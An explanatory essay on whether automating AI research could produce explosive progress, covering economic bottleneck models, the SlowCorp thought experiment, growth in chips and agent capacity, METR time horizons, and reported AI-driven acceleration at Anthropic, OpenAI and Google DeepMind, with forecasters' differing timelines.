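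The strength of a weak link depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, extra output of one task can't make up for a shortage of another at all. At σ = 1 or more, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy, while Tadepalli uses 0.61 for AI research. If AI does a share m of research tasks in unlimited amounts, Tadepalli's model limits total research to

(1 − m)^(−1/(1 − σ))

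times what the human researchers could do alone. This gives the following ceilings:

| Share of research tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.7× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 10× | 27× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 720× | 134,000× |

These gains are much larger than Jones and Tonetti's 20%, partly because human researchers can move to the tasks that AI can't do. When AI does 90% of the work and σ = 0, the whole gain comes from having ten times as many people on each remaining task. The ceilings also assume unlimited AI labour, so actual gains would be smaller. The gains in the table depend heavily on the last few tasks and on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

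Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that automates both production and research over time. Growth accelerates slowly. Even if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes don't explode until around 2060, and only once the last weak links are gone. If machines can never do some tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They describe their figures as preliminary.

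Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different result with a model in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. These effects can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

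Both papers' models produce an explosion once machines can do everything. The papers differ mainly on how quickly that will happen. Jones and Tonetti base their rate on decades of past automation, so their forecast would be much too slow if AI learns new tasks faster than earlier machines replaced old ones. The six-year result assumes that AI does all software research from the start, the step that weak links would delay.

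### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), a post by Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland, approaches the question from the other side. Someone who doubts that faster researchers would speed up AI progress should consider what slower ones would do to it. The post compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing power:

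| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Mixed, with some of the best | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers who think 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that NormalCorp would make progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should bring a similar gain. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

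Davidson and Houlden's exponents give nearly the same answers. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is a factor of 50^0.5 × 5^0.3, or about 11, and the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a factor of 50^0.5 × 50^0.3, or about 23, before counting any difference in quality. But the agreement isn't independent evidence. In a power law, multiplying speed by 50 has the same effect at any starting speed, and the thought experiment illustrates this assumption without testing it.

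Weak links would break the symmetry between cutting an input and adding more of it. A farm that loses 99% of its water loses most of its wheat, but a hundred times as much water adds little. If today's laboratories have about the right balance of researchers and chips, removing researchers could slow progress a lot, while adding more could help only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so the present balance is unlikely to be special. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than we do. Our speed would seem an enormous advantage, but the aliens could make the same mistake of expecting little from it.

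SlowCorp also seems worse off than it should because today's methods suit companies like NormalCorp. It has 625,000 chips for each employee but too little time to complete a normal training run. As one commenter pointed out, a company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have automated its experiments and redesigned its training. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, though nobody knows how much less. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such difficulties, but the difficulties are hard to separate from the intuition that SlowCorp would fail.

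The argument is most useful against someone who is confident that faster researchers would make little difference, since that person has to explain why returns should run out just above human speed. A shortage of near-full-size experiments could be one explanation. The argument also relies more on speed than on numbers, because with an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers helps AutomatedCorp only about as much as a fivefold increase in speed.

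### If numbers, speed or quality matters most

If AI research gains mainly from having more researchers, progress would probably jump and then accelerate more slowly or not at all. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, having a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about eight times as fast. After that, progress would depend on how quickly developers learned to coordinate a growing workforce. Companies with more chips would have an advantage, but a rival with a tenth as many researchers would still progress half as fast.

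If speed matters most, the jump is larger and comes sooner. With the same exponents, a thousandfold increase in speed makes progress 32 times as fast, and governments would have little time to react. But the researchers would soon be waiting for experiments, so progress would depend on faster chips and shorter training runs. A few months of very rapid change would be more likely than a long period of acceleration.

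Quality offers the best chance of lasting acceleration, because a better researcher wastes fewer experiments and can find better ways to organise the rest. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, to see whether better research judgment alone could sustain an explosion. The estimated chance that it could rose from 51% to 88%, assuming that their small tasks represent research at the largest laboratories and that the recent trend continues.

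How far gains in quality can drive the loop depends partly on their source. Better algorithms let a developer improve every copy without buying more chips. If the gains come mainly from larger networks, each copy needs more computation to train and run, so progress would remain tied to the supply of chips.

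## What AI developers are adding now, and how fast progress has followed

Developers are buying chips, running more agents and improving their methods at once, and AI capabilities have risen quickly. Measuring these additions is easier than determining which of them produced the gains.

### Chips and the agents they can run

The supply of AI chips is growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip arrived soon after ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

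The capacity to run agents has grown faster than arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that, across all chips sold to date, agent capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold. Memory explains most of the difference. A chip stores intermediate results for every token in an agent's running text to avoid recalculating them, and it has to read them back each time it writes a new token. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, long conversations strain the chips' fast memory so much that operators have to move some of these results elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* explains that the measure of agent capacity therefore includes memory and the links between chips. Newer chips have improved more in these respects than in arithmetic.

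Epoch AI has also estimated how fast the largest single data centre is growing, and Epoch AI has done the same for the computation that goes into training:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Arithmetic capacity of all chips sold to date | 2.6× | Year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of those chips to run agents | 4.6× | Year to mid-2026 |
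| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | Since 2023 |
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5× | Since 2020 |

Training computation has grown faster than the supply of chips. Developers can keep this up only for a while, by taking a larger share of the world's chips, using them more efficiently or training for longer.

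### How many copies could run at once

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their models are, so any count of the copies they could run is rough. The stock of chips is better known. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a total of over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power. If that total grew 2.6-fold over the year, it would reach about 40 million by the end of December. The estimate below also assumes that:

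- The model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, like Kimi K2.6, the open model that Epoch AI used for a similar exercise in *Is a compute crunch coming?*
- Each copy's running text takes up 10 gigabytes of memory.
- Each copy writes 60 tokens a second, about the speed of Claude Fable 5.1.
- Each H100-equivalent reads one terabyte of memory a second in practice, about a third of an H100's rated speed.

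To write one token for every copy, a group of chips has to read the parameters once and each copy's text once. In a sixtieth of a second, 120 chips can read 2 terabytes, which is enough for the parameters and the texts of 100 copies. Forty million chips make about 330,000 such groups, so they could run about 33 million copies at once.

The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower, depending mostly on how much memory the running text needs. At 100 gigabytes per copy, the same chips would run only about 3 million copies. Larger groups of chips could let more copies share each read of the parameters, but this would at most double the original figure.

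A single developer with a tenth of the world's chips, and a third of those free for its own agents, could run about a million copies. Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts with 30 copies for each human researcher, or 120,000 at a company with 4,000 researchers. So a developer may already have enough chips for that many copies, but not for the speed the forecast assumes. In the forecast, each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Today's agents are typically only several times as fast on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

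### Where the computing power goes

Developers publish little about how they divide their chips between training, experiments and running models. The estimate that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 excludes the chips that served customers, and it predates the heavy use of agents in research.

OpenAI reported in September that its median researcher used over $600 worth of agent time a day, at public prices, in mid-August 2026. By October the median was $2,400, and the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agent use had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as a workday, so 5.7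 workdays equals about two agents per researcher running day and night. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at some point, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

Epoch AI found that this spending had recently doubled about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while the world's capacity to run agents grows less than fivefold. Growth this fast is possible only while researchers' agents use a small share of the chips. They would soon have to compete for chips with experiments, training and paying customers. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

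### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what the added resources have achieved is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

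chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. An agent also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

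*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the analysis couldn't rule out and that might affect the doubling time as well.

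Work inside AI companies gives a lower estimate of what agents can do. In October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on these longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend would imply almost a fourfold rise over the same period. Researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

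The gap is wider if the work has to be reliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons predicted from the models' general test scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human times, because it uses contractors new to a project, who take longer than people who know it. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most real work and are scored automatically, and agents do worse on less tidy tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

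### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar trend. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

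Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, close to METR's figure. But the two measures share many weaknesses. When Epoch AI gave its staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest scores, none met the standard it expects of employees.

Progress on the index sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April of that year and estimates a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

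That explanation still doesn't separate thinking time from better methods. Reasoning models think for longer, but developers also train them with much more reinforcement learning. A new model may also be larger or have learned from more text, and the index and the time horizon measure only the combined result. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test models of several sizes, all trained the same way, under several limits on thinking time.

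The effect of adding more agents is even harder to see, because METR scores individual attempts, so running more copies doesn't raise the horizon. METR also leaves out work that splits easily. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a large team could divide them. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of the original tasks involved working with other agents. A result like the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from about 10,000 agents, would therefore not show up in the horizon.

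### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

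Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on the choice of models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the sustained acceleration appears only with Anthropic's unreleased models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. A figure of 1.4 would make sense if Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

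METR's argument about computing power covers training, not experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when those chips are counted as a separate cause. But growth in research computing can explain an acceleration only if that growth also sped up. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's spending, a fourfold rise each year, is too coarse to show whether it did.

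The same formula can convert researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them into effects on the speed of progress. Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If that applied to all research labour and research computing stayed the same, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast, twice the speedup METR measured. At OpenAI, 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By Greenblatt's exponents, the first answer implies that agents make progress 1.32 times as fast, and the second implies 1.17 times. These are guesses by people with little experience of such trades, but they suggest a much smaller effect than the reports from Anthropic.

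OpenAI's other evidence is also mixed. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more chips, so eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions against crediting agents with the whole increase. Specialists at OpenAI say people still supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But in an interview The News International reported on 29 November, Google DeepMind's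 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Google released several models between the two statements, so both could be true. But the October finding is based on measurements and deserves more weight until Google publishes newer ones. The evidence makes some speed-up likely at Anthropic, but a doubling caused mainly by AI is much less certain, and no other company has shown an effect that large. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

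### What forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, shortened its forecasts in November 2026, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. All of its forecasters now think that AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland's median for this had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

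The forecast depends on agents getting better at research, not just more numerous. Even if agents already did all the thinking in AI research, multiplying their number by 4.6 each year would multiply the pace of progress by only about 1.6 a year, using Davidson and Houlden's exponents. The agents mainly lack research taste, the judgment to choose promising ideas and experiments. The AI Futures Project expects their taste to improve quickly, and doesn't expect a shortage of chips for experiments to cancel the gain.

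The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something similar but a little later. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. His forecast assumes that the methods that worked there will also work in research where feedback is slower and harder to score.

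Ege Erdil, who helped correct the constants in Hoffmann's scaling law, is more doubtful. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A date that late is easier to justify if progress depends heavily on chips, experiments and practical experience, which developers cannot increase as quickly as they can add agents.

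Evidence from the next year or two should help decide between these assumptions. The AI Futures Project's view would gain support if capability indices rose faster at several companies while research computing kept growing at its old rate, or if OpenAI's researchers began to credit agents with the main ideas behind new models. If neither has happened by the end of 2027, the forecast will have been too early.

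Erdil's view would be more plausible if companies ran ten or a hundred times as many agents and the Epoch index still rose by about 14 points a year. The same would be true if chip supply slowed and software progress then slowed too, even as the agents became more capable.

The most useful evidence for Patel would come from tasks without a quick, automatic score. If models began to design evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use, and their success on such work rose as fast as it had in mathematics, the comparison with mathematics would be much stronger. If models kept failing at such work through 2028 while their scores on mathematics and coding kept climbing, that would suggest the comparison doesn't hold.
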